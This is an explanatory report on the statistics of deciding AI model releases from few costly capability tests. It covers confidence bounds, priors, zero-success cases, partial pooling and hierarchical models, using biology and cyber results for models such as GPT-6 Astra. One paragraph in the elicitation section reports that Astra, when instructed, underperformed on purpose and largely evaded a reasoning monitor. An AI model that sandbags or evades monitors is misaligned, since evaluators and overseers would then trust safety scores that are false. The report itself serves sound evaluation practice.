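# Deciding on AI releases and safeguards from a few costly capability tests

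## How a few test results decide a release

Before a large AI company releases a new model, it tests whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Many of these companies have published frameworks for acting on the results. Each framework sets thresholds, which are levels of capability that the company considers too dangerous without stronger safeguards, and the tests are used to check whether a model has reached one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have such frameworks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

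The tests consist of capability tasks, which are problems that show whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Specialists usually build these tasks, and good ones cost a lot to make, so companies have few of them. A decision about a model that millions of people will use may depend on a few dozen or a few hundred questions.

### From a feared harm to a set of safeguards

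OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the steps of its decision on biological risk. A system card is the report a company publishes on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards.

OpenAI feared that a novice could use the model to create a known, severe biological threat. Its framework sets a threshold for this risk, called High, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help. A further threshold, Critical, covers models that could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people.

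No company can check this by letting novices attempt the real task, so OpenAI started from a hypothesis that novices are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (what people learn at the bench and rarely write down). It tested the model on four sets of questions that stand in for that skill. For each set, it chose an indicative threshold, a score it would treat as a sign that the model may have reached High. It based all four thresholds on the performance of human experts.

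| Test | Questions | Comparison group | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | expert consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

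The refusal-adjusted score counts each refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper figure. Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds on that score and two on the raw scores. OpenAI also suspected that two of the tests, the one on tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, were close to no longer separating newer models from older ones.

Given these mixed results, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that trials in real laboratories might change this decision. Astra passed none of the indicative thresholds on a separate group of four tests for Critical, so OpenAI kept the safeguards for High and did not add those for Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI releases a High model only once it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks.

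The step from scores to rating was a judgement, and other releases have depended on similar judgements. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it applied the safeguards for High but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. Anthropic judged in the other direction in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of its upper biological threshold, the ability to stand in for rare experts, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the model before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's ratings for Astra's successor in November: High in biology again, Critical in cybersecurity, and High in AI self-improvement, a first for a model that OpenAI had released to the public.

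*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing tests in the same order, starting with the decision, then working through the threat and the capability it requires to the threshold. In its example, an official worries that software developers might attack the infrastructure they work on. Testing an AI's general programming ability would be of little use, because the developers can already program. The AI would make more difference by supplying a skill they lack, such as moving through a network from one machine to the next, so that is a better capability to test.

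### Why the tasks are few

TroubleshootingBench shows how much work a test can take to build. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures they had used themselves, changing at least several steps if a procedure came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about a realistic mistake and the failed result it led to. Other experts reviewed the work, which produced 52 procedures and 156 questions. Another 12 PhD scientists then took the test so that the model's score could be compared with theirs.

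The tests for the Critical threshold draw on unpublished laboratory results. One uses a company's measurements of 411 variants of a human protein. Another uses an experiment in which researchers sequenced samples daily for 30 days. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a later OpenAI test built on 21 private experimental results from seven academics.

Keeping test tasks secret matters because models are trained on public text that may contain the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public cyber test made from 41 known software flaws, but OpenAI warned that the figure may be inflated. In one task, the model failed with the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled.

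A test can also become less useful over time or stop working. OpenAI retired two of its older Critical tests with this release. In one of them, some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test's software. Replacing a retired test means finding new experts or new data.

Running the tests costs money too. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol for testing whether a model can act autonomously in harmful ways. METR aimed for a protocol that a small team could complete in about a month with a few million dollars, which it considered cheap compared with training a leading model. The longest tasks would take a skilled person 64 to 256 hours. For each task, METR advised budgeting at least twice as much for computing as the human labour would cost, so even one attempt at a long task is expensive.

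Outside testers have little time to add tasks of their own. In one assessment, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit got access to the model on 26 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

### An example with ten tasks

Suppose a company has ten capability tasks and gives a model one run, meaning one attempt, at each. The model solves three. The company would consider the model dangerous if it could solve half of all tasks of this kind.

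Three out of ten is 30%, but a model with a different true success rate could easily have had the same result. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a range of plausible values for the true rate, gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 60%. Over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. Since this one contains the 50% threshold, the company cannot rule out that the model has reached it, meaning it cannot conclude with the stated confidence that the model is below it.

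The company may also know something before the test. Say it believes that there are only two possibilities: a harmless model that solves 20% of such tasks, or a dangerous one that solves 50%. Earlier models were harmless, so it puts the chance that this one is dangerous at 20%. That starting belief is the prior. A dangerous model would solve exactly three of ten tasks with probability 0.117, a harmless one with probability 0.201. Combining these figures with the prior gives the posterior, the belief after the test:

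(0.2 × 0.117) / (0.2 × 0.117 + 0.8 × 0.201) ≈ 0.13

So the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 13%. Someone who began at 50% would end at 37% with the same evidence, so with ten tasks the answer still depends a lot on the prior.

Finally, the company needs a rule for acting on the results. Suppose it treats a model as dangerous if it solves four or more of the ten tasks. A dangerous model will still solve three or fewer about 17% of the time, and the company will wrongly treat it as harmless (a miss). A harmless model will solve four or more about 12% of the time (a false alarm). Lowering the bar to three tasks cuts misses to about 5% but raises false alarms to 32%. With ten tasks, the company can only reduce one error by increasing the other. With 40 tasks and a bar of 14, both error rates fall below 2%.

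Gekker and colleagues point out that a test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a dangerous decision, while one that is too strict holds back useful models and may no longer be trusted when a real risk appears.

### Five sources of doubt

The example assumes that the ten tasks are a random sample of all tasks of their kind, that the company got the model to perform as well as it can, that solving the tasks is evidence about real harm, and that 50% is the right threshold. In a real test, any of these assumptions could be wrong, and results also vary by chance from one run to the next. More runs reduce only the uncertainty from chance.

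**Chance between runs.** A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. METR found that success could vary a great deal between runs with identical instructions, even on the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. Under METR's protocol, if the 95% interval includes the threshold after one run of each task, the tester either reruns all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold or treats the model as above it. The tester must also correct for checking the results several times, because each check is another chance to get a lucky result.

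**The choice of tasks.** Suppose the company runs each of the ten tasks a hundred times, and the model solves the same three every time and never solves the other seven. The company now knows almost exactly how the model does on these ten tasks. But it has learned almost nothing more about how the model would do on other tasks of this kind, and its interval for the success rate on those is still about 11% to 60%.

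*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions that could have been in the test. The two estimates may be close, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also allows for the choice of questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, uses results from 22 models to illustrate that two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the wider population.

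A common way to calculate the uncertainty is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST considers this valid for generalized accuracy but says it overstates the uncertainty for benchmark accuracy. The worrying mistake for safety is the opposite one, in which a tester uses the narrow interval for the fixed set of questions to make a claim about what the model can do in general.

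How much a tester gains from repeating a test depends on the test. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two question sets, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were less consistent across repeated attempts at the same logic question, while more of the variation on the table set was between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic set, and extra questions more with the table set, because rerunning the same questions doesn't reduce the error caused by differences between them.

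A decision about a threshold usually needs generalized accuracy, because someone who wants to misuse a model will bring their own problems. The 52 procedures in TroubleshootingBench matter only as a sample of those problems. Accuracy on the 52 procedures alone is enough for narrower purposes, such as checking whether an update has made a model worse at the same questions.

Comparing the model with human experts on the same questions partly corrects for how hard the questions are, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) make this point about comparisons between models in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, and add that it does not cover questions that happen to suit one side. A set that favours what a model has read over what scientists have done by hand would still overstate the model's ability relative to theirs.

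**Elicitation** is the work of drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, computing budget and training. OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound, since more prompting, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more capability. Poor elicitation therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is. Repeating the test with the same bad prompt makes the score more precise but doesn't correct this error.

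Hardy and colleagues studied how much the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, matters. They analysed 30,859 runs across 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding any number of tasks of the same kind would have raised that reliability by at most about 0.10. Their main dataset had only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and more tasks cannot make up for that. The scaffold may well affect a release decision more than it affects the ranking, because a scaffold that improves every model equally doesn't change the ranking but could raise all of them past a threshold.

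A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would do this unprompted. But because it can, a low score is now weaker evidence that such a model lacks hazardous knowledge.

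**The link from task to harm.** Answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports two results that show this. In one study, people without expertise who used a model had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol than people who had only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the work.

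High and low scores on a test are often not equally strong evidence about the capability of concern. OpenAI's test with the 411 protein variants is more constrained than designing something new, so OpenAI believes that a low score may indicate limited Critical capability. A high score would be weaker evidence, because a model could do well on the constrained problem and still fail at the open one. Testers can make a test more like the real threat by having people attempt a safe simulation of the feared sequence of steps, with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that studies with human participants take longer than automated tests but give better evidence about real-world risk.

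Even a perfectly measured score needs a threshold to compare it with. OpenAI set the threshold for TroubleshootingBench at the 80th percentile of its experts' scores. With only 12 experts, that figure depends on two or three people near the top. The protein test had no human score to use, so OpenAI chose a threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that choosing it was difficult.

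Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has passed it. They also want experts to agree on what would count as passing before the test, when nobody knows which answer would suit them. This has not always happened. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI commissioned a simulation of several weeks of laboratory work that the model had to carry out alone. In the passage that Turner quotes, the company acknowledges that it does not yet have an indicative threshold for the result.

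## No successes on seven tasks: the hardest cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra

A model that fails every task in a group may still have the ability being tested. GPT-6 Astra failed all seven tasks in its hardest cyber tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes three sets of tasks it gave to Astra and to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

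The largest set, FrontierCyber, uses real software and devices, such as databases and phones. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that nobody plants a flaw for the model to find. The model gets a fixed goal, such as reading protected data, and succeeds if it produces evidence that only a working attack could reveal. Before any model attempts a challenge, Irregular places it in one of four bands of predicted difficulty, from Easy to Elite, based on features such as the strength of the system's defences and how closely security researchers have already examined the system. A smaller set, CyScenarioBench, tests whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack from beginning to end.

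| Result | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, mean success rate | 59% | 27% |

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns attacks on hardened (strongly defended) systems, and the Elite challenges come closest to testing this. Astra's overall success rate of 38% has a 95% interval of about 32% to 45%, if the 226 challenges are a random sample of their kind. But only 3% of the challenges are Elite, so this fairly narrow interval mostly reflects performance on easier targets.

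### What seven failures rule out

Let p be the share of all Elite-type challenges that Astra would solve. It fails one chosen at random with probability 1 − p, and it fails n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that solves 10% of such challenges would fail all seven 48% of the time, so its seven failures would be no surprise. A model that solves half of them would fail all seven less than 1% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which seven failures have a probability of exactly 5%:

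(1 − p)^7 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

A tester can therefore rule out success rates above about 35% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For n failures and no successes, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It is one-sided because the tester only needs to know how high the rate could be.

Astra's results in the other bands show how weak this bound is. It solved 30% of the Medium challenges. If its success rate on Elite challenges were also 30%, it would still fail all seven about 8% of the time. So at 95% confidence, the tester can't even rule out that Astra solves Elite challenges as often as Medium ones. Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges, and at that rate it would fail all seven Elite ones 27% of the time. Both models get the same bound of 35%, although Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges overall.

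A Bayesian calculation gives a slightly lower figure if it starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After seven failures, the posterior is a Beta(1, 8) distribution. Given that prior, there is a 95% chance that Astra's rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. This is the exact formula with eight failures instead of seven, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one more failed task. The exact bound needs no prior, and the method behind it gives a correct bound at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate.

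A stronger prior changes the bound more. Suppose the tester expects a success rate of about 10% and uses a Beta(1, 9) prior. The 95% upper bound is then 28% before the model attempts any tasks, and seven failures lower it to 17%. Much of the reassurance comes from the tester's initial belief, which would need its own evidence.

Failures are also weaker evidence against low success rates than against high ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of this evidence by comparing how probable an all-failure result is under a higher and a lower success rate. The same method works for the Elite challenges. Suppose a dangerous model would solve half of them and a harmless one 20%, and the company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Seven failures reduce that chance to about 1%. If a dangerous model would solve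 10% and a harmless one 5%, seven failures reduce it only to about 15%.

### Why the usual formula fails

The most common way to calculate a 95% interval is to take the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a success rate, the standard error is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of tasks. When p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A single failure on a single task would give the same interval, even though one failure can't show that the model would never succeed.

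The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. Seven results are too few for that, especially when the rate is close to zero and can't go below it. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results, doesn't help either, because every sample drawn from seven failures contains only failures.

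In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several methods for calculating intervals around a success rate. They simulated 80,000 sets of results from known success rates, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions in each set, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's method and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, which both did well even on small sets. They consider the exact method too cautious because its intervals are wider than necessary.

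Some of that caution is useful for ruling out a dangerous capability. Wilson's method gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 28% for seven failures. But a model with a true success rate of 28% would fail all seven tasks about 10% of the time, twice the 5% error rate the tester meant to accept. The main simulations also drew true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so a method can do well on average and still do badly at the low rates that matter for the hardest tasks.

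### How many failures would be enough

A tester needs 29 straight failures to rule out a 10% success rate at 95% confidence, because 0.9^29 is below 5%. Ruling out a 5% rate takes 59 failures, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299, a figure Kaur also gives.

| Failures in a row | Exact 95% bound | Bayesian 95% bound, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 23.8% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 9.5% |
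| 59 | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and defining its capability level as the difficulty at which the rate falls to a chosen value, such as 10%. Seven failures are too few to show whether Astra's rate is below 10% in the Elite band. To show that it is, the tester would need 22 more Elite challenges, and Astra would have to fail them all.

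A single success would raise the requirement to 46 tasks for a bound of 10% and to 93 for a bound of 5%. Even a weak model that solves 2% of such challenges has a 44% chance of solving at least one of 29, so a company that insisted on 29 straight failures would often raise a false alarm.

New challenges are expensive to build because FrontierCyber needs racks of real devices, ways to reset them between runs, controlled networks and experts to review the results. Running the model can cost much less. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, two other challenges cost $3.81 and $40.18 per run, and 59 runs at the higher price would cost about $2,400. Elite runs may well cost more, but the larger problem is building 52 more Elite challenges that differ enough from the first seven.

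Adding older results doesn't solve this problem. Systems get easier to attack as their flaws become public and harder as vendors fix them, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the set and at the same time. Earlier models' failures also poorly predict how the next model will do. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that no model had solved any part of its suite of multi-step scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol later solved 7 of 11 scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

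### Solved once or solved reliably

Astra solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, but on average only 59% of its runs succeeded. If every scenario has equal weight, its average on the nine it solved was about 66%.

The "solved at least once" measure gives full credit for a single success, so it rises with the number of runs. A model with a 10% chance of success per run has a 65% chance of solving a scenario at least once in ten independent runs, and a 96% chance in thirty. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of scoring models on 20 questions with ten runs each. Counting a question as solved after any success inflated the scores and made the models harder to tell apart.

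The two measures can rank models differently. Irregular's third set contains 22 shorter tasks in three areas. Astra solved 20 of them at least once, while Irregular had earlier reported that Sol solved all 22. Yet when Irregular compared the two models directly, Astra had the higher mean success rate in every area, although its mean for evading detection was only 52%.

The better measure depends on the attacker. One of the challenges in *When Success Rates Mislead* had a success rate of only 1.7%, but at $3.81 per run, a success would cost about $224 on average. Many attackers could afford that if they could keep trying. But if a failed attempt would alert the defenders, an attacker needs a high chance of success within the first few attempts.

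The number of attempts also affects what a zero means. If a tester counts a challenge as solved after any success in ten runs, the 35% bound applies to the share of challenges that the model can solve within ten runs, and it might solve more with more runs. Irregular recommends reporting how much the tester spent on an unsolved task, because failure after $10,000 of computing is stronger evidence of inability than failure after $2. Its report on Astra gives neither the spending nor the number of runs for the Elite challenges. Attempt limits also vary among other developers. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an Anthropic result that allowed 30 attempts per task and a Gemini report that allowed between 5 and 30.

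Even a low upper bound on the chance of success per run offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. With a 5% chance per run, 14 independent runs give a better than even chance of at least one success. In a task with several stages, the risk also depends on whether a failure wipes out earlier progress. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four stages, each of which a model has failed ten times in testing. If each failure sends the model back to the start, someone could make at least 169 attempts at single stages before the tester can no longer be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If the model keeps its progress, they could make only 10.

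### What the 35% bound assumes

The bound applies to real attacks only if the seven challenges represent them. Systems that Irregular can set up and reset in a laboratory are not a random sample of the systems that attackers target. In separate tests, Astra did break into hardened software, and OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. Kaur requires a safety test to have enough trials, inputs that match real use, and results that hold beyond the specific items tested. A confidence bound accounts only for the number of trials.

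The calculation also treats the seven outcomes as independent. FrontierCyber pairs different systems with different goals, so several challenges can involve the same phone or program. A model that can't get past one system's defences may fail every challenge on it. If the seven Elite challenges involved only three systems, and challenges on the same system always had the same outcome, the tester would have only three independent results and the bound would be 63%.

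*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on maths problems made from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the model's score across selections of problems was 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

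A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates but typically about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software project.

A tester can use the same correction to calculate how much information repeated runs add. Suppose Astra had failed ten runs at each Elite challenge. Treating the 70 failures as independent would give a bound of about 4%. If runs at the same challenge were as closely correlated as problems from the same maths template, the 70 failures would count as about nine independent ones, and the bound would be about 28%. The tester couldn't tell from the failures which figure is closer, because estimating ρ requires results that vary. They would have to estimate it from other challenges, such as those in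 the lower bands.

The Elite label is also a prediction, and predictions for the other bands were not very accurate. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly with each step from Easy to Hard. Some of this may be chance, but Irregular acknowledges that a single predicted score can be wrong and advises judging capability across the whole set. Some of the Hard challenges that Astra solved may have been as difficult as the Elite ones, in which case its lack of Elite successes partly reflects how Irregular sorted the challenges.

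An Elite challenge may also be impossible for any attacker to solve in the time allowed, since nobody knows a solution when Irregular builds it. Failing an impossible challenge is not evidence of a lack of skill. If two of the seven were impossible, only five failures would count, and the bound on Astra's success rate at solvable challenges would rise to 45%.

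## Partial pooling across 22 targets: OpenAI's Sandbox Bench

When a test has only a few tasks of one kind, a tester may also want to use the model's results on related tasks. Those results are some evidence, but a model can be far better at one kind of task than at another. Partial pooling uses the related results without assuming that all the tasks are alike.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 hacking challenges inspired by software in its own systems. The targets are runtimes, which execute other code; parsers, which read files in a particular format; and egress proxies, which control what leaves a network. The model gets the source code and succeeds if it recovers a secret string the target protects. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, meaning the software's maintainers didn't yet know about them.

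| Group | Solved | Success rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| Parsers | 5 of 14 | 36% | 16% to 61% |
| Egress proxies | 1 of 3 | 33% | 6% to 79% |
| All targets | 10 of 22 | 45% | 27% to 65% |

OpenAI surrounds the runtimes with further layers, such as hardened virtual machines, so its security doesn't depend on this software alone. It uses the test to find out which first layers to strengthen, and for that the three groups matter more than the total.

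### Separate estimates or a single one

The simplest approach is to estimate each group's success rate from its own results. For runtimes this gives 80%, but that is only four successes on five targets. The high rate could be partly luck, because if Astra's ten successes had fallen on the 22 targets at random, four or more would have landed on runtimes about 11% of the time.

The opposite approach assumes that all three groups have the same true success rate, which gives a single estimate of 45%. The interval is narrower than for any one group, but the estimate applies only to a mix in which 14 of every 22 targets are parsers. Weighting the groups equally would give an average of 50%.

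*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by weighting each kind of task by how often people will use the model for it. Software engineers call these weights an operational profile. The right profile for a cyber test is hard to know because attackers choose their targets, and an attacker who knew that Astra was good at runtimes might attack only runtimes.

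### The beta-binomial model

Partial pooling gives each group its own success rate but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution. For tests with right and wrong answers, a standard version is the beta-binomial model:

y ~ Binomial(n, θ)

θ ~ Beta(α, β)

Here n is the number of targets in a group, y is the number the model solved, and θ is the group's true success rate. The beta distribution is the prior for θ. It has the same effect as α earlier successes and β earlier failures, so it is worth α + β observations. After the test, the estimate for a group is:

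(α + y) / (α + β + n)

Suppose the prior has its mean at Astra's overall rate of 10/22 and is worth six observations. Then α is about 2.73 and β about 3.27, and the estimates are:

- Runtimes: (2.73 + 4) / (6 + 5) ≈ 61%
- Parsers: (2.73 + 5) / (6 + 14) ≈ 39%
- Egress proxies: (2.73 + 1) / (6 + 3) ≈ 41%

Each estimate is a weighted average of the group's own rate and the overall rate. The group's own rate gets a weight of n / (n + 6), where n is the number of targets in the group. That weight is 70% for the parsers, 45% for the runtimes and 33% for the proxies, so the estimates for the small groups move furthest toward the overall rate. The proxies end up with a higher estimate than the parsers, although Astra solved a smaller share of the proxies.

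This calculation counts the runtimes twice, because the overall rate of 10/22 already includes them. Astra solved 6 of the other 17 targets, or 35%, and a prior with that mean would lower the estimate for runtimes from 61% to 56%. A full hierarchical model avoids this double counting by estimating α and β along with the success rates. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, do this by giving α and β priors of their own.

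### How strong the prior should be

The table compares the prior worth six observations with a weaker one worth two and a stronger one worth 22, as many as the whole test contains.

| Method | Runtimes | Parsers | Proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 80% | 36% | 33% |
| Partial pooling, prior worth 2 | 70% | 37% | 38% |
| Partial pooling, prior worth 6 | 61% | 39% | 41% |
| Partial pooling, prior worth 22 | 52% | 42% | 44% |
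| Single estimate | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The estimate for parsers hardly changes, but the estimate for runtimes ranges from 52% to 70% under partial pooling. The right strength of pooling depends on how much groups of this kind differ, and three groups provide little evidence about that. Astra's results are 2.7 times as probable under the prior worth 22 observations as under the one worth two, and slightly more probable still if the groups don't differ at all. These ratios are too small to settle which strength to use.

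A test with more groups would help. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise on testing AI agents that used 79 fraud tasks from six sources, with 4 to 28 tasks from each. Six groups would still give only a rough estimate of how much sources differ, but a better one than three would.

A strong prior can also produce the conclusion by itself. Longjohn and colleagues simulate two models, A and B, which answer questions from three tasks. B is slightly better on a task with 200 questions and equal to A on two much larger ones. A hierarchical analysis detects a difference between their averages that an analysis without a prior misses, but its prior is equivalent to about 4,000 observations, 20 times the number of questions in the small task. That prior also has a mean of 52.5% for B and 50% for A, so it favored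 B before either model answered a question. Longjohn and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge can be hard to obtain and to express as a distribution.

One response is to use a set of plausible priors and report the range of answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose this because people often disagree about any single prior. For Sandbox Bench, a tester could report that Astra's success rate on runtimes is between 52% and 70%, depending on how similar the tester assumes the groups are. A range is less convenient than one number, but the company can see how much the answer depends on that assumption.

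### Why repeated runs are not new tasks

Runs are grouped too, because several runs of the same task have that task's difficulty in common. Suppose a tester gives a model T tasks and R runs at each. If the tasks are a random sample of their kind, the variance of the average score, as an estimate for all such tasks, is:

σ²(task)/T + σ²(run)/(TR)

σ²(task) measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and σ²(run) measures how much the result varies between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

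Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that ignoring this makes a score look more precise than it is. They simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing each task's true success rate uniformly between 0% and 100%. The average score was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points when they grouped the runs by task and 2.5 points when they treated all 400 runs as separate tasks.

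The smaller figure gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 53%, while the correct one gives about 34% to 63%. A company with a 60% threshold that used the smaller figure would wrongly believe it had ruled out a dangerous model.

The formula also shows how best to spend a fixed number of runs. With success rates spread evenly as in the simulation, σ²(task) is 1/12 and σ²(run) is 1/6, so the expected standard errors are:

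| Tasks | Runs per task | Expected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 |

Treating runs as new tasks therefore overstates the precision, as if the test had 400 different tasks instead of 20. Even with unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks, the standard error would still be about 0.065.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made many runs at a single task in its newest and hardest cyber test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and in which nobody had planted a way to break in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, succeeded in all 12 runs.

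Twelve successes in 12 independent runs show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on this network is above 78%. They don't show how often it would succeed on other networks, because a single task (T = 1) provides no estimate of σ²(task). Some decisions don't depend on the rate across other networks, because breaking into one such network is enough to cause concern.

### HiBayES

AISI has developed HiBayES, a general method for analysing tests with several such levels. AISI's short introduction presents it as a way to get reliable results from the small samples that expensive tasks allow. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics and applies the method to three examples.

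The simplest version resembles the model for Sandbox Bench, but it works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a success rate:

correct answers in group j ~ Binomial(n(j), p(j))

log-odds of p(j) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The method estimates the average μ and the spread σ together with each group's own rate. When σ is small, the groups are alike and their estimates move close together, while a large σ leaves the estimates nearly separate. Testers can add more levels, such as questions within subjects and subjects within models.

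The first example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates its success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). An ordinary 95% interval for coding would run from about 44% to 50%, so with this much data the method hardly changes the result for each group. Luettgau and colleagues describe the usual error bars as much narrower and potentially misleading, but they are comparing a 95% interval with error bars of one standard error.

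HiBayES changes the overall estimate much more. The average over all answers is about 78%, and it mostly reflects reasoning, which has more than five times as many questions as coding. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two groups, with an interval wide enough to cover both. Whether that is better depends on whether coding and reasoning matter equally to the decision.

The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four sets of questions. HiBayES found much the same differences as ordinary significance tests, and also showed how large they were. GPT-4o clearly led on two of the sets, but its lead was much smaller on one of those two than on the other.

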